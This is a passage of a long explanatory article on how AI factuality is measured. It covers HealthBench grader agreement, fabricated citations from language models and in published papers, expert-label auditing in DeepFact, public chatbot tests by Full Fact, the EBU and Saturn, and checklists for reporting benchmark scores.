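HealthBench's checker, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but neither level of agreement is very high. The checker scored 0.709 on macro F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 in an independent rerun. A checker that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, because physicians judged 77% of them met.

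In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on the consensus criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of the replies and criteria they graded. The rate was higher for criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the behaviors that mattered in the Oxford trial and the vomiting case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Doctors therefore disagree most about the right reply when information is missing, as it often is in a patient's first message.

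Disagreement between checkers matters more for a single reply than for the benchmark average. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, but their scores for the same case differed by an average of 23.5 points. Random differences mostly cancel out over thousands of cases, but systematic differences between checkers remain. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation but stricter on the consensus criteria, so no single correction would make their scores comparable.

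The agreement figures also cover only whether a reply meets the criteria. Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that grading against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations". That is probably true for evaluating the reply, but the test ends before the patient reads it, so even a perfect checker would not measure the decision that follows.

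### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians, and a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product, running on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, while human physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 64.7, with the correction to its HealthBench values applied.

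Replies lose points for omissions, as on the original test, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that most of what they wrote was wrong. The benchmark also overrepresents difficult cases by design. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, describes the standard version of the score as adjusted for length. Without an adjustment, a model could gain points by writing more, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

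OpenAI also reported that physicians had rated 99.6% of the product's responses as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. That figure is the share of responses that physicians found acceptable in conversations about care, documentation and research, while the product's score of 59.0 measures how fully its replies meet a list of criteria on harder cases. If the 99.6% held in daily use, a clinician who asked ten questions a day would get an unsafe or inaccurate response about once every 25 working days, with nothing to identify it.

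## Research reports with citations: when expert labels are wrong

Deep research tools, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search the web, read many pages and write a long report with citations. The citations should help people who can't judge an answer themselves, because they can open the source and check. But checking a report fully means finding out whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether that sentence is true, and whether the report leaves out evidence that would change its conclusion.

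A report can pass the first two checks and still mislead. Suppose it states that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and cites a 2011 study in *JAMA*. The study exists and supports the sentence. But a 2024 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, with longer follow-up, found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The two studies looked at different outcomes, so the sentence may still be strictly true, but a patient who expects to take the medication for years would want to know about the second study.

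That claim comes from an older benchmark that *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) re-examined. *DeepFact* also gives an example in which the cited source is itself wrong. An AI-written report stated that some researchers train dedicated models to evaluate long texts, and cited a 2025 paper. The paper does describe an earlier study this way, but that study used existing language models as judges and did not train any. An automatic checker that opened the cited paper accepted the sentence.

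### Invented references, with and without search

Models invent references most often when they have to recall the literature from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without web search for references in four fields, then looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. The share without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A web search found 8 of a sample of 75 unmatched references, so some of them were real.

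How often a model invents references depends on the topic as well as the model. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%) in literature reviews on mental health, with rates of 6% for major depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The headline of Mallett (2025), *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, probably counts real references with wrong details as fabricated. The University of Washington (2026) reported that GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its research citations in another test. OpenScholar, a system that retrieves papers before it writes, invented none in computer science or biomedicine, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

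Systems that search the web can still invent citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. It counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. By this definition, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. These rates aren't comparable with Naser's, because a real paper with a garbled address counts as invented here.

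The two deep research agents in the test invented 10.7% of their 15,430 web addresses, while the eight simpler systems invented 4.8% of 7,839. This is weak evidence that deep research makes the problem worse, because most of the agents' addresses came from Google's, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than six of the eight simpler systems. Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its links, the share that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

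### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors, editors and reviewers. Two large audits of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, produced results that look almost the same. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) found an invented reference in 1 of every 458 papers from 2025, or 0.22%. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rate of 0.27% for August 2025.

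However, the first figure is a share of papers and the second is a share of references. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% is roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers. The other audit's rate is about 0.3 per 100 papers, less than a fortieth of that.

The methods explain at least part of this gap. Topaz and colleagues left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many invented references they missed, as Practical Neurology notes, so their count is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the share of references missing from scholarly databases had risen since before ChatGPT, without identifying individual invented references, so anything else that made references harder to match would raise their estimate. They still consider it a lower bound because their matching was lenient.

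Both audits show a steep rise. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with fabricated references rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Peer review doesn't catch most fabricated references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to publication, 85.3% of the references they classed as hallucinated remained in the published versions.

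Faulty software can also make real references look invented. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. After a reader questioned the figure, İlter replaced it with 0.14% (13 of 9,012 references) in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined other text to valid identifiers. None of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms was invented. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained 9 of the 13 invented references. Two of the 13 had the correct identifiers of real papers but altered titles and authors, so checking only whether the links worked would have missed them.

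Checking flagged references by hand avoids most false accusations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, checked 464 suspicious references this way and confirmed that 30 were invented.

### Working links that don't support the sentence

A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it, as with the real but irrelevant cases that legal tools cite. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on a set of 130 research questions. They paired each sentence with each page it cited, and a language model judged the pairs. These are some of the results, as shares of pairs:

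| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Over half of the pairs in GPT-5.4's report failed the last test, but someone who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily conclude that the report is sound.

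Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures faithfulness to the cited page. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for business research, similarly calls any finding that lacks a citation "unfactual", so a true sentence can fail both tests.

The test of support is also strict. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against each page even though the two together support it. The test also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not be meant for all of them. The number of failures is therefore a poor estimate of how many sentences a careful reader would reject.

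The supported share fell when the models did more research. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which information came from which page. Another possible reason is that longer research produces more sentences that combine several sources, which this test penalizes.

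### Testing the experts

Checking whether a sentence is true is harder, because the evidence may be in papers the report never cites. Researchers who build automatic checkers for this usually compare the checkers' verdicts with experts' labels. Faulty reference answers had already distorted scores on short questions, and Huang and colleagues at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University suspected the problem would be worse in long reports, so they tested the experts first.

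The experts were PhD students who had published in their fields, which included public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions, and three AI systems answered them with reports. The students picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims from each. The sample was weighted toward claims that were important to the report or that an automatic checker rated as doubtful.

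The researchers knew the correct labels for a quarter of the claims. They had planted errors in some of these, for example by swapping two studies' authors, or by changing one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The rest of that quarter were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

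Working alone, the experts judged 87 of these 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The experts' score therefore mostly reflects how many errors they missed. If they accepted all 23 good claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%). If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 (73%). Either way, they missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in reports on their own specialty.

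### Auditing the labels

Huang and colleagues then used models to find mistakes in the experts' labels. Their procedure, which they call Audit-then-Score, has four steps:

1. Experts label each claim and give a reason. These labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares the two arguments and either keeps the label or changes it.
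4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the model against that version.

They repeated this with stronger models. The last two rounds used DeepFact-Eval, their own checker, which reads the whole report, searches for relevant papers and generates follow-up questions about each one.

| Round | Model disputing the labels | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on known answers |
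|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* suggests that the experts improved because comparing two concrete cases is easier than finding and weighing all the evidence from scratch. This is plausible, but the experts also returned to the same claims in every round. No comparison group rechecked its labels without a model, so part of the gain may come from a second look.

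When the experts and the model disagreed, the experts usually changed their labels if the model was right and kept them if it was wrong. In the first audit, the model was right about 40 known-answer claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts corrected 32 of them. It was wrong about 23 that they had got right, and they kept their labels on 19. The experts and the model made the same mistake on another 16 claims, which went uncorrected because the procedure audits only disagreements.

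### A perfect checker that scores 80%

Label errors matter most when the checker is better than the people who wrote the labels. Suppose experts label 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported, and 800 of the labels are right. A perfect checker will match only those 800, so its measured accuracy will be 80%. A checker that gives the same label as the experts every time will score 100%, although it is wrong about 200 of the claims.

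If the checker's errors are unrelated to the experts', its measured accuracy is

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the accuracy of the labels and *b* is the true accuracy of the checker. The second term counts the claims that both get wrong. The table uses the accuracy of DeepFact's first and last labels on known answers as examples, along with the 80% above.

| True accuracy of the checker | Labels 60.8% right | Labels 80% right | Labels 90.9% right |
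|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 58.6% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| 100% | 60.8% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

With the worst labels, removing every error from a checker that was 80% accurate would raise its score by only four points. In practice, the checker's errors are often related to the errors in the labels, which makes the score even harder to interpret. If 80% of the labels are right, a measured accuracy of 80% could come from a perfect checker or from one that is right only 60% of the time.

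Something like this seems to have happened on ExpertQA, whose claims also have labels for whether they are true. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, which would give it a score of 55%. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. The 55% therefore badly understates the checker's accuracy. But reviewing only disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because it leaves out claims that the checker and the label both got wrong.

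### Whether the models bend the labels

Letting models dispute the labels they are scored on could pull those labels toward the models' own habits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe several safeguards. The experts didn't know how good each model was, and they were warned that both the models and their own labels contained errors. Some claims also have known answers that stay fixed. Accuracy on these claims should fall if models are misleading the experts, but it rose in every round. The team plans a new expert review for future versions whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts. Each published score should also be reported with the version of the benchmark used.

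The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if the expert and a second model both agreed. This raised accuracy in round 2 from 86% to 88%, but lowered it in round 3 from 90.9% to 90.2%.

These safeguards address bad revisions, but a model can gain an advantage even if every revision is correct. Take the 1,000 claims with 200 wrong labels, and two checkers that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both start with a measured accuracy of 74%. If only the first checker's disagreements with the labels are reviewed, a perfect auditor will correct the 180 wrong labels that the checker caught. On the other 20, the checker made the same mistake as the experts, so its errors are still scored as correct. It now scores 92.0%, while the second, equally accurate checker scores 88.4%.

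DeepFact-Eval had this advantage over some of its rivals. With GPT-4.1, it scored 83.4% on the final labels, while the best competing system, GPT-Researcher, which had not challenged any labels, scored 69.1%. That 14-point gap is much larger than the 3.6 points in the example, and no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the known answers, which the audits couldn't change. DeepFact-Eval is therefore probably the better checker, though its lead may be somewhat inflated.

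The low scores of the older checkers VeriScore (52.5%) and SAFE (55.9%) are harder to explain away. Accepting every claim would have scored higher, because about 59% of the test claims were supported. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims, so a developer who used it to check research reports would greatly overstate the reports' error rate.

Huang and colleagues plan to let models do most of the auditing, with experts checking periodically. The known answers would then matter more as a safeguard, but they are much better for detecting when auditors miss errors than when they reject good claims. Only 23 of the 143 claims with known answers are good, so if the auditors began to reject one good claim in ten, their accuracy on the full set would fall by less than two points.

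## Everyday questions asked repeatedly: Full Fact and other public tests

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they need ID to vote or how tax works on a pension than to request a research report on control theory. Many also use chatbots to follow current events. In a 2026 survey by the UK regulator Ofcom, one in five people used AI to get news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). Charities, broadcasters and companies have tested chatbots on questions like these. Their results make headlines, but the testers usually hand-pick the questions, so the error rates don't measure how often users will get a wrong answer.

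### Twenty-two questions over ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In its first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They used five criteria:

- factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
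- transparency: the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: the information is current
- consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is reworded
- civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current, and they varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Even so, a trade site headlined its article *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (Disrupts, 2026).

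Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between the UK's four nations. One topic in the test was voter ID, which voters must show at council elections in England but not in Scotland or Wales. The answer "Yes, you need ID to vote" would be right for a council election in Leeds but would mislead a voter in Glasgow. A grader who expects the answer to mention the difference will fail it, while a grader in Leeds who checks only the main claim may pass it.

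The criteria can also conflict. A chatbot that gives the same answer every day is consistent, but if the rule it is asked about changes during the test, its answer has to change to stay correct.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An answer can change by chance, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time. The chance of a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Over ten weeks, the chance of seeing this at least once is

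1 − 0.84^10 = 83%,

even if nothing about the chatbot has changed. A tester who asked once would most likely record a correct answer and miss the fact that one user in five gets a wrong one.

The company may also change the product without announcing it, or the correct answer may change. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave £7,500 as the threshold for declaring donations to political parties. The threshold had risen from £7,500 to £11,180 in November 2023, so a tester who hadn't updated the reference answer would have marked the chatbot's answer correct.

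A fairly simple design can separate these causes:

1. Ask each question several times a day, each time in a new conversation.
2. Ask a fixed version of the same model too, with web search turned off. Companies often offer dated versions to software developers.
3. Save every answer, and record the dates between which each reference answer was correct.

Here are invented results for the donation question, in a test where the threshold rises at the start of week 8:

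| Weeks | Live chatbot answers £7,500 | Fixed version answers £7,500 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 80% | 80% | £7,500 |
| 5–7 | 95% | 80% | £7,500 |
| 8–10 | 95% | 80% | £11,180 |

In the first four weeks, the answers vary within a single day and both versions are equally unreliable, so the variation is random. In week 5, only the live chatbot improves, either because the company has changed it or because its web search has started to find better pages. In week 8, neither version changes its answers, but the live chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to at most 5% because the correct answer has changed to £11,180. A tester with the old reference answer would still report 95%. If the chatbot then switched to £11,180, that tester would wrongly record a sharp fall in accuracy.

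The saved answers help to show whether a change came from a new model or new search results, because they often list the pages the chatbot used. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) tested the effect of new pages by asking chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks. Multiple models gave misinformation both times, so putting a correction on the web isn't always enough to fix a chatbot's answers. The fixed version is only a rough control, since it lacks the hidden instructions and tools that the company adds to its chatbot.

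Repetition gives a better estimate of how a chatbot handles these 22 questions. It reveals nothing about a twenty-third.

### News answers in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC assessed many more answers but did not repeat the questions daily. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One of the questions was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

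The failure rate in the EBU's 2025 study depends on what counts as a failure. The press release from the EBU (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. The journalists graded sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact as well as accuracy, and only 20% of the answers had major problems with accuracy. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included.

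The 45% also depends heavily on one product. Tech Brew (2025) gives the rates for each assistant:

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem | Answers with a sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The plain average of the first column is 45%, or 34% without Gemini. Most of Gemini's failures seem to have been missing or misleading attributions. Google could have cut several points from the headline figure by fixing how Gemini credits its sources, without correcting any facts.

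An earlier BBC study from February 2025 found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU study used the same method but added countries, languages and graders, so the drop to 45% is weak evidence that the assistants improved. A repeat with the same questions would be more informative. Mallett reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round in 2026.

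Neither study showed how often people make the same mistakes. The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and a comparison with humans to the BBC's test. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether switching from the chatbot to another source would leave someone better informed.

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and, for comparison, four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. The chatbots passed on falsehoods less often than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*,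 2026).

A year earlier, NewsGuard had found false information in one of every three answers from ten chatbots, according to *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025). The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so they don't show how much chatbots improved in between. The comparison with search engines is more useful because both were given the same questions in the same test.

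### What counted as wrong in 57% of financial answers

In September 2026, several outlets reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it may benefit if the public distrusts general chatbots.

Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, some at specific settings such as "reasoning" or "max". The headline figure excludes one retired model. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026).

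This standard, like the all-or-nothing rule in Harvey's legal benchmark, gets harder to meet as the number of required items grows. That may explain much of the gap between the models' 54% pass rate on easy questions and their 12% pass rate on hard ones. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would pass 53% of questions that needed six items and 12% of those that needed twenty.

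Randall also gives a partial breakdown of the failures. If each failed answer has one type, the shares of all answers are:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other types | 36.1% | 21% |

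More than half of the failures were therefore incomplete answers, and about a quarter of all answers failed mainly for some other reason. That is still a lot, and leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as a false statement. But most readers would take the headline of Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) to be about false advice.

Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning failed 39% of the time, while the free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%. Free models failed 63% of the time on average and paid ones 49%, which implies that about ten of the 17 models were free. If Saturn had tested more paid models, the headline figure would have been lower. Each model gave 605 answers, but five answers to one question often share the same mistake. The sampling margin on Opus 5's result is therefore between 4 points, if the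 repeated answers are independent, and 9 points, if they always agree.

Individual failures show that the models can make expensive mistakes, whatever the right average is. In one case, Haiku explained a pension rule incorrectly, which could have cost the user £17,500 in tax. In another, a model invented a rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Both examples come from 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the *Financial Times*' coverage.

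Another article, headlined *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey), describes research on the overall direction of the advice, which was to save more, diversify and take less risk with age. The advice adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. Both headlines can be right, since a chatbot can recommend a sensible savings plan and still leave out the deadline for a tax return.

### From chosen questions to ordinary use

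The error rate that users experience depends on what they ask. If a share *w* of their questions is of a difficult kind, with an error rate of *h*, and the rest have an error rate of *e*, then the overall rate is

*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *e*.

Suppose a chatbot gets 60% of questions about differences between the UK's nations wrong and 2% of other questions. A test with equal numbers of each would report an error rate of 31%. If only 5% of users' questions are about those differences, the error rate for users is 4.9%. The testers could measure the error rate for each kind of question perfectly and still overstate the overall rate by a factor of six, because they don't know how often users ask each kind. OpenAI's tests on real conversations have an advantage here, since the company can see what people ask.

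Using far more questions helps only partly. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about UK government services, so it is less likely than a 22-question test to miss a kind of failure altogether. But if each question counts equally, an error about a rule that affects a few hundred people lowers the score as much as an error about one that affects millions.

An error rate also doesn't measure what people end up believing. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute studied how British people used AI for political information around the 2024 election and how this affected their knowledge. The results suggest that using AI more for this purpose may not increase belief in political misinformation. That is compatible with Full Fact's findings, because a chatbot can state an outdated threshold and still leave someone better informed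 than before.

### Why outside tests are still worth running

A hand-picked question can reveal a serious fault even if nobody knows how common it is. Full Fact has shown that several chatbots treat a rule from one nation as if it applied across the UK. Without an estimate of the overall error rate, a company can look for the same fault in other questions, and a user in Scotland can learn to name the country when asking. The British consumer organization Which? found similarly specific errors, such as Copilot stating that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a canceled or delayed flight.

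Outsiders can also test what companies have little reason to publicize. A company chooses which of its own results to release, and OpenAI has changed its published measures of hallucination several times. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish results in full, and the first report includes the questions and reference answers. Someone who thinks the voter ID answer is wrong can therefore point to the exact wording and dispute it, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for its ChatGPT traffic figures.

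Testers that are independent of AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. Broadcasters want assistants to credit and represent their journalism properly, and the EBU study graded assistants on that. Saturn has a product to sell. These interests may affect which questions the testers choose and how strictly they grade, though they don't make the results false. Publishing the questions therefore matters for these tests too.

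Publishing the questions lets a company fix those 22 answers and leave similar ones wrong. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, and a rising score on the same questions would be hard to interpret. Full Fact could check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. If chatbots improved only on the published questions, the companies would probably have fixed particular answers rather than the underlying problem.

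## What a report on a factuality score should disclose

Most factuality scores come with far less information than Full Fact's. Governments and researchers have proposed rules for what a publisher should disclose, but few bind a company that advertises an error rate for a chatbot.

### What publishers disclose now

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. (Andrew Bean also led the Oxford medical advice trial.) They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts excluded another 77 and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the remaining 445.

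About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 17% chose any of their questions at random from a defined set, and 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A larger sample doesn't correct for badly chosen questions. For example, a math exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles awkward numbers. SimpleQA has the opposite bias because its questions are deliberately difficult.

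These percentages are also subject to measurement error. Two reviewers coded a random 46 of the papers, and their mean agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. If each reviewer had the same error rate whether the correct answer was yes or no, about 14% of the answers would be wrong, and a reported 16% could come from a true share of only 3%. The true share is likely closer to 16%, because whether a paper uses statistics is probably easier to judge than most of the questions. But errors of this kind would make current practice look better than it is.

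The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably produce most of the scores that buyers see. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these, with 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders' records contained 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

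Some of the missing settings may appear in documents the database doesn't capture, so the figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of everything companies have disclosed.

Readers also can rarely compare a score with one from another source. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size.

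Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. For a factuality score, a publisher would have to:

1. define the property, including whether an error means a false statement or an unsupported one
2. measure only that property, for example by testing whether the required answer format affects the score
3. choose questions that represent the whole task
4. explain the limits of any reused questions, and compare results on the old and new sets
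5. check whether models saw the questions in training, and keep some questions private
6. report the sample size and the uncertainty
7. analyze the errors
8. justify the claim that the score measures the property

Bean and colleagues don't expect every test to satisfy every item. They recommend publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each item skipped. Abstentions and a checker's false alarms can change a factuality score a great deal, but the checklist has no separate items for them because it is for benchmarks in general.

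### Testing whether a metric tracks errors

The last item on the checklist, justifying the metric, is the hardest. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, made an early attempt to define what a factuality metric should be able to do. They were concerned with summaries, and by "factuality" they meant faithfulness to the original document, but their five conditions are useful for other checkers too:

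- Boundedness: a flawed summary scores somewhere between an unrelated summary and a correct one.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- Robustness: the metric works for different types of error.
- Generality: it works for different types of text.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments.

The researchers added one, two or three errors to correct summaries and scored the results with ten metrics. These are some of the average scores for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entity error changes a detail such as a name, and the other errors include replacing "increased" with "decreased".

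| Metric and type of error | Correct summary | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, entity | 9.32 | 9.22 | 9.16 | 9.10 | 4.94 |
| ROUGE-L, other | 9.32 | 9.42 | 9.49 | 9.55 | 4.94 |
| FEQA, entity | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 1.18 |
| BERTScore, entity | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | 80.08 |

ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, rose with each added error of the second type and ended above the score for a correct summary. FEQA, which turns a summary into questions and looks for the answers in the document, did much better. Three entity errors lowered its score by 45% of the distance between a correct summary and an unrelated one. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, fell by only 15% of that distance. Both metrics had a correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors, so a publisher who reported only the correlation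 would hide the large difference in how strongly they respond to errors.

FEQA did well on planted errors but poorly on real ones. On 250 machine-written news summaries that people had checked, its scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the errors, whereas a working metric's correlation should be clearly negative. BERTScore had the strongest correlation of the ten metrics, at only −0.17, and it had none on summaries of conversations. Planted errors are a good way to rule out a bad metric, but anyone publishing a score also needs to check a sample of real output.

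These metrics are old, but the conditions still apply to language models used as checkers. Later experiments by Ramprasad and Wallace suggest adding a sixth condition, that harmless rewording should leave the score about the same.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Even a perfect checker leaves open what a score on a particular set of questions measures. Psychologists approach this problem by comparing several tests. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different properties. Here are scores, in percent, for three models that took both SimpleQA and the FACTS tests:

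| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS memory test | FACTS document test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 76.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30.6 | 62.1 |

SimpleQA and the memory test both measure recall of facts, and they rank the three models in the same order, with large gaps between scores. The document test gives Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 nearly the same score, so it seems to measure something else. A publisher would hope for this pattern, but three models are far too few to establish it.

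SimpleQA and the memory test could also agree partly because both report plain accuracy, which rewards models that are more willing to guess. Comparing the models' accuracy on attempted questions and how often they decline to answer would help to separate the effect of guessing from that of knowledge.

With results from many models, researchers can estimate these relationships using a latent factor model. In the simplest version, which Kearns takes as a starting point,

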